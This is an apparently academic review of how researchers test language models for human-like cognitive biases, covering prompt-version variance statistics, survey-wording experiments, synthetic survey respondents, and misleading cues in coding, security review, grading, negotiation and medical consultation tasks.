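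A control sentence rules out one alternative explanation for one prompt, but it doesn't show that the bias would appear if the researcher described the same situation differently. According to Bose's summary, Pagliaro tested 11 biases on eight models in 2026 and separated sampling error, which comes from collecting a limited number of answers to each prompt, from variation between versions of the prompt. For most of the biases, the variation between versions was larger. Many effects were significant when Pagliaro analysed individual trials but not in a more conservative test across prompt versions.

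To see how this can happen, suppose a researcher writes five versions of a vignette and collects 100 control answers and 100 treatment answers for each version. The table gives invented figures for the share of answers that matched the option associated with the bias.

| Version | Control | Treatment | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 68% | +28 |
| B | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| C | 40% | 46% | +6 |
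| D | 40% | 36% | −4 |
| E | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Average | 40% | 48% | +8 |

If the researcher pools all 1,000 answers, the 8-point shift has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points and a p-value of about 0.01, which most journals would accept as significant. If the researcher instead treats the five versions' shifts as the data, their standard deviation is about 16 points. Dividing that by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the confidence interval runs from about −12 to 28 points, with a p-value of about 0.32. The average shift is still 8 points, but there is little evidence that it would appear in a sixth version.

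Collecting more answers to the same prompts would not help. With 1,000 answers to every prompt and the same percentages, the pooled interval would narrow to about 6 to 10 points, but the interval based on the five versions would stay the same. The researcher needs more versions. Five are also too few to show that there is no effect. The two largest shifts in the table may point to a feature of versions A and B worth investigating.

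The right analysis depends on the claim. A company that always uses version A has good reason to worry about a 28-point shift, whatever the results for the other versions. Someone who claims that the model has a framing bias is making a claim about untested wordings, and so has to treat the versions as the sample. Bose's own framing comparison is limited in this respect because it used one textbook scenario and one invented scenario. Its 160 answers per condition give fairly precise rates for those two scenarios, but little evidence about whether other invented scenarios would also produce a larger effect.

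### A checklist of controls

Which of these controls a study needs depends on its claim. For example, a researcher testing the effect of irrelevant text in a loan application may not be adapting a famous experiment, and so would not need to disguise one.

| Control | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Run the task with and without the experiment's name | The effect appears only with the name |
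| Replace textbook content with an invented equivalent | The effect mostly disappears |
| Attribute the same number to a random source and a reliable one | The answer moves only with the reliable source, so the model may be using evidence |
| Vary how much the model knows about the answer | The index is near 0 on known facts and near 1 where the anchor is the only information |
| Replace the cue with neutral text of the same length | The neutral text moves the answer as much as the cue does |
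| Write many versions and treat each as one observation | The shift changes direction between versions, or its confidence interval includes zero |
| Change the answer format | The effect disappears or reverses with a different number of options or estimates |
| Count refusals and unreadable answers in each condition | More answers are missing in one condition than in the other |
| Check that the control answers leave room for a shift | Nearly every answer is the same in both conditions, so finding no effect means little |

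## Using survey-wording experiments as the test

Survey-wording experiments are closer to real use than most laboratory vignettes and just as easy to control. Pollsters have compared wordings on people since at least the 1940s, so researchers often know which way a change should move the answers before they try it on a model. The questionnaires already exist and were written to collect opinions rather than expose errors. Most importantly, some researchers and companies now ask models to fill them in.

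Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, list six uses for models as survey respondents: running pilot studies, comparing draft wordings, calculating how many participants a study needs, enlarging samples of hard-to-reach groups, checking new questionnaires for demographic bias, and replacing human participants altogether. These uses differ in what the model must get right. A pilot study needs only the right direction of effect, while a sample-size calculation also needs the right spread of answers. Comparing wordings has the most specific requirement. A model can help a designer predict whether "forbid" will get different answers from "not allow" only if it reacts to those words as people do, and a model that matches average opinion on every topic could still fail to do so.

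*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) cites Krosnick's 1991 theory of why wording affects people's answers, which is that respondents often "satisfice", or settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A tired respondent may tick the first option that seems reasonable, or agree because agreeing is easy. A language model doesn't get tired, so the only obvious reason to expect the same effects is that it learned from text that people wrote.

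### Five changes that move people's answers

Tjuatja and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults who take surveys online. They paired each question with a changed version designed to produce one of five response biases established in people. The examples in the table are simplified illustrations, not Pew's own questions.

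| Response bias | Pairs | Example of the two versions | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 176 | "Will pensioners be better or worse off in 30 years?" / "Wouldn't you agree that pensioners will be better off in 30 years?" | Choose the suggested answer more often |
| Allow/forbid | 40 | "Should the city allow or not allow street music?" / "Should the city forbid or not forbid street music?" | Choose "not allow" more readily than "forbid" |
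| Response order | 271 | Options from "very important" to "not important" / the same options reversed | Favour options near the top of a written list |
| Opinion floating | 126 | A scale with a middle option and no "don't know" / the same scale with "don't know" | Choose the middle more often when "don't know" is missing |
| Odd/even scale | 126 | Five options including "neither" / four options without it | Move to the mild options on either side when "neither" is missing |

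Each bias has its own score, based on how many answers move between the relevant options. For acquiescence, the score is the number of times a model chooses the suggested option in the leading version minus the number of times it chooses that option in the original. For response order, the score compares how often a model chooses the same option at the top and at the bottom of the list. The human patterns come from earlier experiments, mostly on other questions, so models and people are compared on the direction of a shift, not its size.

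Some of the five tests are easier to pass than others. When a questionnaire drops "neither", everyone who would have chosen it has to pick another option, and the mild options are the nearest. A model that picked at random would also choose the mild options more often on the shorter scale. A model's agreement with people on allow/forbid is more informative, because the two versions offer the same choice and nothing forces the answers to differ.

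### Typing errors as a control

Tjuatja and colleagues added three non-bias perturbations to check that a model was not simply reacting to any change in the text. One replaces a letter ("govexnment"), another swaps neighbouring letters ("govenrment"), and the third scrambles everything between a word's first and last letters ("gvnoemrent"). People can usually read such words, so these changes should not shift their answers. Applying the perturbations to the original questions brings the total to 2,578 pairs, including the 739 for the five biases.

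The researchers sampled 50 answers to each version of a question. Suppose a model chooses "better off" in 22 of 50 answers to the original pensions question and in 34 of 50 to the leading version (these counts are invented). That is an increase of 24 percentage points, in the direction people's answers are expected to shift.

Suppose that a typing error in the original question raises the count from 22 to 31. The error has nothing to do with pensioners, yet it changes 9 answers, or 18 percentage points. The leading version is only 3 answers ahead of the misspelt one. With samples of 50, the standard error of that difference is about 5 answers, so this question provides no real evidence of acquiescence. If the typing error had moved the count by only 1, the case for acquiescence would be much stronger.

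One question can't settle the matter either way, so Tjuatja and colleagues averaged the changes over all the pairs for a bias and used a t-test to check whether the average differed from zero:

t = average change / (standard deviation of the changes / √number of pairs)

If the 176 acquiescence pairs had an average change of 4 answers and a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would be 20/√176, or about 1.5, and t would be about 2.7. If the true average change were zero, a t-value that far from zero would occur less than 1% of the time. The test treats each question, not each sampled answer, as one observation.

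They scored the typing errors in the same way. Errors that raised the count on some questions and lowered it on others would average out to roughly zero, so a significant result means that the errors shifted answers in a consistent direction. This could happen if, for example, a garbled question makes a model default to one option. If that is the first option, and the leading question also suggests the first option, confusion and acquiescence will shift answers in the same direction.

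A model behaves like people on this test if the bias produces a significant shift in the human direction and the typing errors produce no significant shift. A more direct method would subtract the typing-error shift from the bias shift for each question and test the difference. When both shifts are significant, separate tests can't show whether the model reacts far more strongly to the leading wording or equally to both.

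### What the first models did

The nine models date from 2023 or earlier. Six were Llama 2 models from Meta, with a base model and a chat model in each of three sizes. The others were Solar, a Llama 2 model that another company had trained to follow instructions, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five biases, and all of them changed their answers after harmless changes to the questions. Models trained on human preferences generally reacted less to the changes that affect people and more to typing errors, which don't. A general loss of sensitivity does not easily explain this, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time should resist typing errors as well as leading questions.

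Tjuatja and colleagues also found that the models that best reproduced the distribution of opinion among Pew's respondents were not the ones that reacted to wording as people do. This result matters most for anyone choosing a model to stand in for people, because matching opinion distributions is the more common test.

These findings are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of models, but the design still gives researchers a specific comparison to repeat on newer systems.

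### Letters, positions and near-random answers

Option order is a larger problem than one test out of five would suggest. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and the Bureau's 2019 data contain answers from about 3.2 million people. The researchers measured the probability of each option's letter as the next token, rather than sampling answers, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

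To compare questions with different numbers of options, they used normalised entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread:

Normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that go to option i, and k is the number of options. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all options are equally popular. A 90/10 split on a two-option question gives 0.47, and an even split between two of the options on a four-option question gives 0.50. Tjuatja and colleagues used the same measure for a model's uncertainty about a question, because wording is thought to influence people more when they are uncertain.

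In the census data, normalised entropy varied greatly between questions. Respondents divided almost evenly by sex, but most answered "no" when asked whether they had given birth in the past year. The entropy of the models' answers varied little between questions. It depended mainly on which model was answering, with larger models spreading their answers more evenly.

The explanation was that the models preferred particular letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put each question's options in many orders and calculated each model's A-bias, which is the probability that it chooses whichever option is labeled A, minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. If a model chooses A 80% of the time on a two-option question, its A-bias is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. All the models had substantial A-bias, especially those with up to a few billion parameters. GPT-2 would seem to represent a mostly male or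 a mostly female population depending on which sex was listed first.

Option A is normally listed first, so A-bias could be a preference for the letter or for the position. In a further experiment on several families of base models, the researchers shuffled the letters and positions separately. Both had an effect, but letter effects were more common. When they replaced the letter B with I, small models preferred I, which fits the idea that models favour letters that often begin an English sentence. Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the letter effect but strengthened the position effect.

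Averaging over all the orders cancels these preferences. With the preference for A removed, the base models' normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question, whatever the model's size, which means they were choosing almost at random. Models with instruction training varied more from question to question but did not consistently come closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

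This casts doubt on some claims about whose opinions models share. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics, and that they poorly reflected the views of widowed people and those over 65. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the first groups had the most evenly spread answers in those surveys and the widowed and over-65s had the least even, so a program that picked options at random would show the same pattern of alignment.

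The prompts described nobody in particular, so an even split was a sensible answer when the models were asked for a person's sex. This does not explain their answers to the question about giving birth, where "no" is the better guess for almost anyone. The results also stayed much the same when the models were asked to answer as if they lived in a US household, although the researchers could afford to try this only on models with public weights.

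### The same options at the end of the list

Rupprecht and colleagues ran the wording test on newer models with a more international questionnaire. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as trust, religion and democracy. Nine post-trained models answered the original and eleven changed versions of each question, each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 answers. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

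All nine models chose an option more often when it came last, although the researchers expected them to favour early options, as people do when they read a questionnaire. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option over 20 times as often at the end of the list as at the beginning. Although the models received the options as text, they behaved more like people who hear an interviewer read the list aloud, which is mainly when people prefer late options.

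Differences between the two studies may explain why this result seems to conflict with the preference for A, which is normally the first option. The census experiment labelled its options with letters and this one used numbers, and the models and prompts also differed. The paper also describes the reversed lists inconsistently. In the main text, "not important" becomes number 1 when the list is reversed, but the published example moves "very important" to the end and keeps it as number 1. The result is easier to interpret if the lists followed the example, because then each option kept its label and only its position changed. Either way, researchers can't assume that a new model will favour the first option or the last.

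Other human patterns appeared only in some models. Adding a middle option moved the average answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini and Mistral 7B towards the centre of the scale, while smaller models were inconsistent. Removing "don't know" barely affected the larger models but moved some smaller models' answers slightly towards the centre. The researchers also tried adding a sentence telling the model that the answer was very important to their research and that it had better not refuse. This had no effect or slightly reduced refusals in the larger models, but increased them in Qwen2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B.

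Some models also left many questions unanswered. On questions about elections, Qwen2.5 7B chose no option on the scale 91.3% of the time, even with the original wording, so any average shift for that topic would be based on very few answers.

The same group later built these changes into a software toolkit. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit and reports the detailed results. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after a change.

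| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Random wrong letters | Letters swapped | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 52% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 68% | 73% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 81% | 58% | 65% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 39% | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 11% | 5% | 11% | 2% |

For the two strongest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini, random typos affected about as many questions as reversing the options did, and more than removing the "don't know" option. This supports the earlier finding that models react to changes that should not matter. But the typos were frequent. In the published example, half the words in the question contain one, and "Family" becomes "Famizy". Rupprecht and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would answer such a question normally.

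Paraphrasing is an even less certain control. The researchers count it among the changes that shouldn't affect people, but survey methodologists study wording because some paraphrases do, such as replacing "not allow" with "forbid". If a model answers a paraphrased question differently, the model may be unreliable, or the paraphrase may have changed the question in a way that would affect people's answers too.

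The measure also does not separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary randomness. If a model chooses one of two options with a probability of 0.9, and a change of wording has no effect on it, two sets of 25 answers would still have identical counts only about 19% of the time. Small models gave more varied answers to repeated prompts, so they would score lower than large ones even if wording affected both equally. Asking the original question another 25 times would show how much of the difference comes from randomness.

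Kreutner and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a model sees the other questions in a survey, a choice that rarely arises with human respondents. They asked ten models to play 7,530 participants in an American election survey who had rated their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. The models received the 16 questions separately, one after another in a single conversation, or all at once. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distribution of answers within demographic groups was about 8% closer to the human one when the questions were asked all at once than when they were asked separately. The average error for individual respondents hardly changed, at 17.7 points against 17.9. The best format differed between smaller models, so a result from one format may not hold for another.

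### Audits of synthetic respondents

Wording experiments test how answers change with a question's wording. Audits published in 2026 compare whole sets of simulated answers with real ones. The best of them also measure how well a simple statistical method does without a language model, a comparison that earlier work often lacked.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a Lithuanian survey of 263 employees, with 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. They gave profiles of real respondents to 37 models and scored the simulated answers on six kinds of similarity to human data, including the spread of answers and the correlations between them. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82 after being fitted to other respondents. The real answers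 of the 100 people the models imitated scored 0.89.

There are some large differences behind the similar-looking overall scores of 0.81 and 0.89. The typical spread of one respondent's answers was 0.79 points in the models and 1.19 in people, so the simulated employees avoided the ends of the scale. A simple classifier could tell every model's answers from human ones almost perfectly. A statistical model trained on simulated answers predicted outcomes for real people less accurately than guessing the average for everyone (R² = −0.14, against 0.28 after training on real answers). The simulated data also contained significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none, so a researcher who relied on it would have reported relationships between attitudes that the human data did not support.

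The comparison with the copula is slightly unfair to the models, because a copula needs human answers to the same questions, and a researcher who already has those answers has less need of a simulation. The comparison with the human score of 0.89 doesn't have this problem, and the models fell short of that score.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, made a similar comparison on two larger surveys, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. Their simplest baseline was a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the survey of American social attitudes, the models at best matched the table. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest baseline. The models still reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, so good aggregate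 results can coexist with poor predictions about individuals.

The models also made people's answers too predictable. In real data, a person's politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated data, it explained up to about 67%. Chen and colleagues simulated about 100 respondents per question, and chance variation in a sample that small can add several percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

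Chen and colleagues tested how this would affect a decision by using the simulated answers to choose which group a product or campaign should target. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and their answers pointed to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. On the values questions, in up to 41% of cases, the models also produced divisions between groups that did not exist among real people.

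The Lithuanian results were less alarming. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the job role in a profile, the models' answers moved by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other staff. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. Job role may invite less stereotyping than political identity. The two studies also measured different things, since this one changed a single line of a profile and the other compared whole groups of simulated people.

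Adding demographic detail, the usual way to make simulated respondents more realistic, may not help. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared models' answers with and without a description of up to eight attributes, such as age, income and religion. Across more than 70,000 pairings of a US respondent with a question, the descriptions brought no clear overall improvement and often made the models' answers match the real ones less closely. The effect was small for most questions, and most of the decline came from a few questions and small subgroups. The two models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, are old or small, so this is weak evidence about the best current systems. The audits by Chen and colleagues and by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė are more relevant to those systems.

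None of these audits tests whether simulated respondents react to wording as people do. The closest result is from the Lithuanian study, where switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average simulated answer by 0.26 points. The employees answered only in Lithuanian, so there is no human figure to compare this with.

### How much closer this is to real use

For simulated polling, survey-wording experiments are a much more realistic test than questions about the height of Mount Everest, because the test and the job have the same input, a published survey question, and the same output, a choice from a list. A designer who plans to try out draft wordings on a model can therefore treat the acquiescence and allow/forbid results as direct evidence about that job.

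Even these studies don't fully match how people simulate polls, which usually involves describing a respondent in the prompt. Rupprecht and colleagues described nobody, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described respondents only in their additional tests of whole questionnaires. In a better test, pollsters would give each version of a new question to a random half of a human sample, and researchers would give both versions to simulated respondents with the same demographics. They could then compare the size of the wording effect as well as its direction, on questions the model can't have seen in training.

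For most other uses, a survey question is still an artificial task. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice is an unnatural constraint on models that normally write freely, and that their findings may not extend to ordinary conversations. They used the format because, without an instruction to pick an option, the models rarely gave an answer the software could score. Earlier work they cite found that models often contradict their multiple-choice answers when they can respond in their own words. So a shift from "agree" to "disagree" on a survey may not appear in the advice the same model gives a user on the same subject.

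The results on option order probably extend further than those on opinions, because many working systems also choose from lists. A model might sort complaints into five categories or pick the best of four job applicants. Developers can check whether order affects the choice by shuffling the options and counting how often the choice changes. Averaging over the shuffled orders removes a preference for a letter or position, but it can't produce a judgement if the model has none, as the base models' near-random census answers show.

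## Building the bias test into a working task

Survey-wording experiments are realistic tests only for systems that answer surveys. For other systems, researchers can use a human bias as a guess about how the system might fail at its actual task, add a cue for that bias to its ordinary input, and count the failures. But material in a real task is often relevant to the answer, so a system that responds to the cue may be behaving sensibly.

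### From a human bias to a coding error

Jones and Steinhardt developed this method in 2022 for models that write code. They first change the input in a way that shouldn't change the right answer but should cause errors if the model has a particular bias. They then measure how far accuracy falls and check whether the wrong outputs contain the specific error that bias would produce. A fall in accuracy alone would be weak evidence of the bias, because almost any clumsy change to a prompt can cause one.

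Their main test used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests that check whether the code works. Drawing on the framing effect, they placed an unrelated, unfinished function before each problem. The function ended in a planted line, such as one that prints "Hello world!" or one that does nothing. OpenAI's Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems but only 2.4% to 10.6% of the altered ones, depending on the planted line. That line appeared in 81% of Codex's outputs on average, compared with 4.5% without the added function. Salesforce's CodeGen solved 25.6% of the original problems and 1.5% to 11.0% of the altered ones.

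The test is only loosely related to the framing effect, since it doesn't describe the same problem in different terms. This hardly matters, because the error is directly visible in the copied line.

In the anchoring version, the added function was closely related to the problem. It began with lines from a correct solution and ended with wrong ones, such as a loop that printed each input. When the prompt also supplied at least one line of the correct solution, Codex used the loop in 32% to 61% of its answers and the print statement in 26% to 44%. It often mixed these lines with its own code, which resembles the partial influence of anchors on people, and some of the mixtures worked.

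The most harmful errors came from a test based on attribute substitution, the human habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex to write code that would delete only files that used every software package on a list. Codex was right on 90% of prompts when the list had one or two packages, but with three or more, its code deleted the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts, often by deleting any file that used even one of the packages.

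Whether copying a planted line is an error depends on how the output is judged. Jones and Steinhardt point out that programmers who leave one function unfinished may well leave the next one unfinished too, so the copy could be a good prediction of what a programmer would write. The copy is a mistake only because the user wanted working code. Codex and CodeGen are obsolete, and their scores are no guide to current coding models, but researchers can still use the method.

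### Wrong suggestions to coding agents

Current coding agents can read a whole project, run commands and test their own work, so they have more opportunity to notice a misleading cue. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether they do by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to existing benchmark tasks. A typical suggestion began "I think the issue is in" and named the wrong file. For the coding tasks, a model that had been given the correct solution wrote the suggestions. The automatic tests stayed the same, and the wording left the agent free to disagree.

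The table shows the percentage scores without and with the wrong suggestion. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro contain programming tasks in real projects, Terminal-Bench contains command-line jobs, and τ²-bench contains customer-service requests.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 | 53.8 → 37.2 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 88.8 → 65.8 |
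| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 85.6 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 71.0 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 89.2 → 79.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 89.1 → 68.8 |

Scores fell in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Skill at the original task gave little protection. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified but lost 14.5 points there, more than any of the Gemini models. A system instruction warning agents about this kind of misdirection helped only partly.

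In the customer-service tasks, a simulated customer held a mistaken belief, for example that an upgrade to business class would solve the problem. The customer had instructions to give way if the agent objected, yet every model lost at least 10 points. The models lost more when the customer demanded a detailed explanation first.

There is strong evidence that wrong suggestions harm current agents. The ranking of the models is less certain, because on Terminal-Bench each Gemini model got suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT got suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, the wrong suggestion also replaced any guess about the cause in the original bug report, so part of the harm may come from losing a useful hint.

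Users often know where the fault is, so a good agent should take their suggestions seriously. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of 119 repair tasks in scientific software, found that well-grounded information improved agents' average performance, while poorly aligned guidance could anchor them on the wrong approach. To test whether an agent can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to supply both, because an agent that ignored all advice would lose nothing if every suggestion were wrong.

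### True and false reports about the same code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) made this comparison for models that look for security flaws. They used pairs of functions in C and C++, one with a flaw and the other with the flaw repaired. With each function, the model could receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or a check added by the repair as missing. The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 verdicts.

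False assurances did much more harm than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Models disputed them far more often than false assurances, apparently because an alarm led them to look for the check, which they then found. True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance.

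The models could have checked every note, since the code was in the prompt. Telling them to be sceptical did not reliably make them check, and the instruction that worked best at first failed on new data. Liu and Gao had more success when they asked the model to verify each note in a separate step and then showed it which notes had failed. This recovered 12 points of the accuracy that one model had lost to false assurances, but a second model gained only about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant.

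Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested cues that carry less information about the code itself. Eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 435 flawed functions and the repaired version of each. The prompts varied the author's seniority, the stated purpose or consequences of the review, or the verdict of an earlier automated analysis.

Prompts that stressed the damage from a missed flaw, instead of the delays from false alarms, raised flaw detection by 25 points on average, but also raised false alarms by 26 points. The models labeled code as flawed more often but were no better at telling flawed code from sound code. A test that used only flawed functions would have made this look like an improvement.

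The effects of earlier verdicts varied more between models. Labelling the code "VULNERABLE" instead of "SAFE" raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate by 28 points and its false-alarm rate by 32. The same change lowered GPT 5.2's detection rate by 9 points and its false-alarm rate by 11.

These models were poor at the task even without the cues. In the authorship experiment, half of the functions had a flaw. Of the functions the models flagged, only 49% to 55% were flawed, so their verdicts were little better than guesses. Cues like these might have less influence on a model that can analyse the code properly.

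### Grades and error counts

Companies also use models to grade the output of other models, and an earlier grade may still be in the prompt when a revised answer comes back for review. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, an August 2026 study, added notes with an earlier score to the grading prompt. It used 20 texts and a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The earlier score was a random number below 4. The texts never changed, so a judge working independently should have given the same average grade with and without the notes.

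The notes lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average grade fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the eight models without a reliable effect, and its average grade changed by 0.01 points.

This may not be anchoring in the strict sense, because anchoring should lower the grade more when the earlier score is lower. On one piece of creative writing, the notes shifted nearly all of GPT-4.1's probability from a grade of 5 to a grade of 4, and the shift was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have been responding to the statement that an earlier version had failed. On a summary, however, its grades rose with the earlier score, so the explanation may vary between tasks.

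In the same study, people had sorted 441 messages from a business messaging system into three compliance categories. An older model had put 222 of them in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it couldn't see the older model's labels, but only 11.3% when it could. The older model had been right about the other 219 messages, so the researchers invented a wrong label for each. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it could see the invented labels.

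Every label in this test was wrong, whereas in practice some would be right. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 alone classified about 49% of all 441 messages correctly, and the older model had classified 50% correctly. The older model's real labels were therefore about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own judgement, so it would be reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give them some weight. Doing so would still defeat the purpose of a second opinion, because GPT-4.1 can't correct the older model's errors if it adopts them.

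A warning to ignore the notes removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages but did not reduce the shift in GPT-4.1's grades for the summary. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is safer.

When a model has to find errors, a number in the prompt can change how many it reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven marked errors. Some prompts gave no number, and others stated an exact number of errors that was correct, two too high or two too low.

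When the number of errors given in the prompt was raised by four, two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. Two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more, though they reported too few errors whatever the prompt said. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one without a hint. When told there were six, it reported the same one and five that did not exist.

In a follow-up with 83 passages, Yang compared prompts that gave no number with prompts that gave the true number. The true number raised a score based only on the count by 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised a score for making the right corrections by 0.04. An evaluation that used only the count would have greatly overstated the improvement.

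In the main experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 even scored higher on identifying the right errors when given the false low number. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.28. The score penalises false findings heavily, and GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many without a hint, so the low number probably led it to drop some doubtful ones.

Yang acknowledges that the models may simply have been following instructions. "This text has exactly six errors" is close to a request for six. Either way, the total would mislead someone who relies on it.

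### Opening prices in a negotiation

Some working tasks have no correct answer, and price negotiation is one. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from a data set of online sales. In the anchoring condition, the seller had instructions to open above its target price. The researchers scored the outcome for the seller as follows:

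Seller's score = (agreed price − lowest acceptable price) / (target price − lowest acceptable price)

In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Under the study's rule for setting limits, the seller's lowest acceptable price was $1,836. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two agreed on $2,150, for a score of 314/714, or 0.44. With the instruction, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450, for a score of 0.86.

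On average, the instruction raised the seller's score from 0.61 to 0.98 when GPT-4o played both sides, and from 0.15 to 0.78 when Llama 3 did. The score also rose with GPT-4 and Qwen2.5. Telling the buyer about the tactic lowered the seller's score only to 0.92 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Llama 3.

Takenami and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning before answering makes buyers less susceptible. QwQ, a reasoning model developed from Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 points as a buyer, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5. But OpenAI's o1 lost 0.40, slightly more than GPT-4o's 0.38, and had an advantage only when it had information about the tactic. All four models are now old.

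The experiment shows that the tactic works, but it can't establish that the opening number caused the whole gain. The instruction may also have made the seller concede less later. In the apartment example, the opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, which is more than we would expect if the buyer were only drawn towards the new opening price. A high opening price can also be real evidence that the seller won't go much lower. A cleaner test would use a scripted seller that makes the same later concessions whatever its opening price.

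In 32 of the 50 negotiations that the researchers examined, GPT-4o reported being more satisfied as a buyer after the high opening, although it had usually paid more. Someone who judged an agent's bargaining by its satisfaction ratings could miss this loss.

### Patients with a diagnosis in mind

A person who consults a model about symptoms may already have a diagnosis in mind. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated consultations with 1,273 multiple-choice cases based on the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o mini played the patient, and the model under test had three rounds of conversation before choosing one of four answers. In the biased version, the patient favoured a plausible wrong answer throughout and emphasised the details that seemed to support it.

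GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8% for GPT-4o and from 72.8% to 65.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For o1-mini, a reasoning model, it fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. Newer models may do better.

Zuo and colleagues also found that the model chose the answer the patient favoured in 81.0% of GPT-3.5's errors and 46.7% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. They compare these figures with one third, the share expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers. This baseline is too low, because the patient always favoured the wrong answer that GPT-4o mini had rated as most plausible and misleading, and that answer would attract extra errors anyway. This may explain Gemini's figure, but GPT-3.5's is too high. The share of errors that fall on the same answer in ordinary consultations would be a better baseline.

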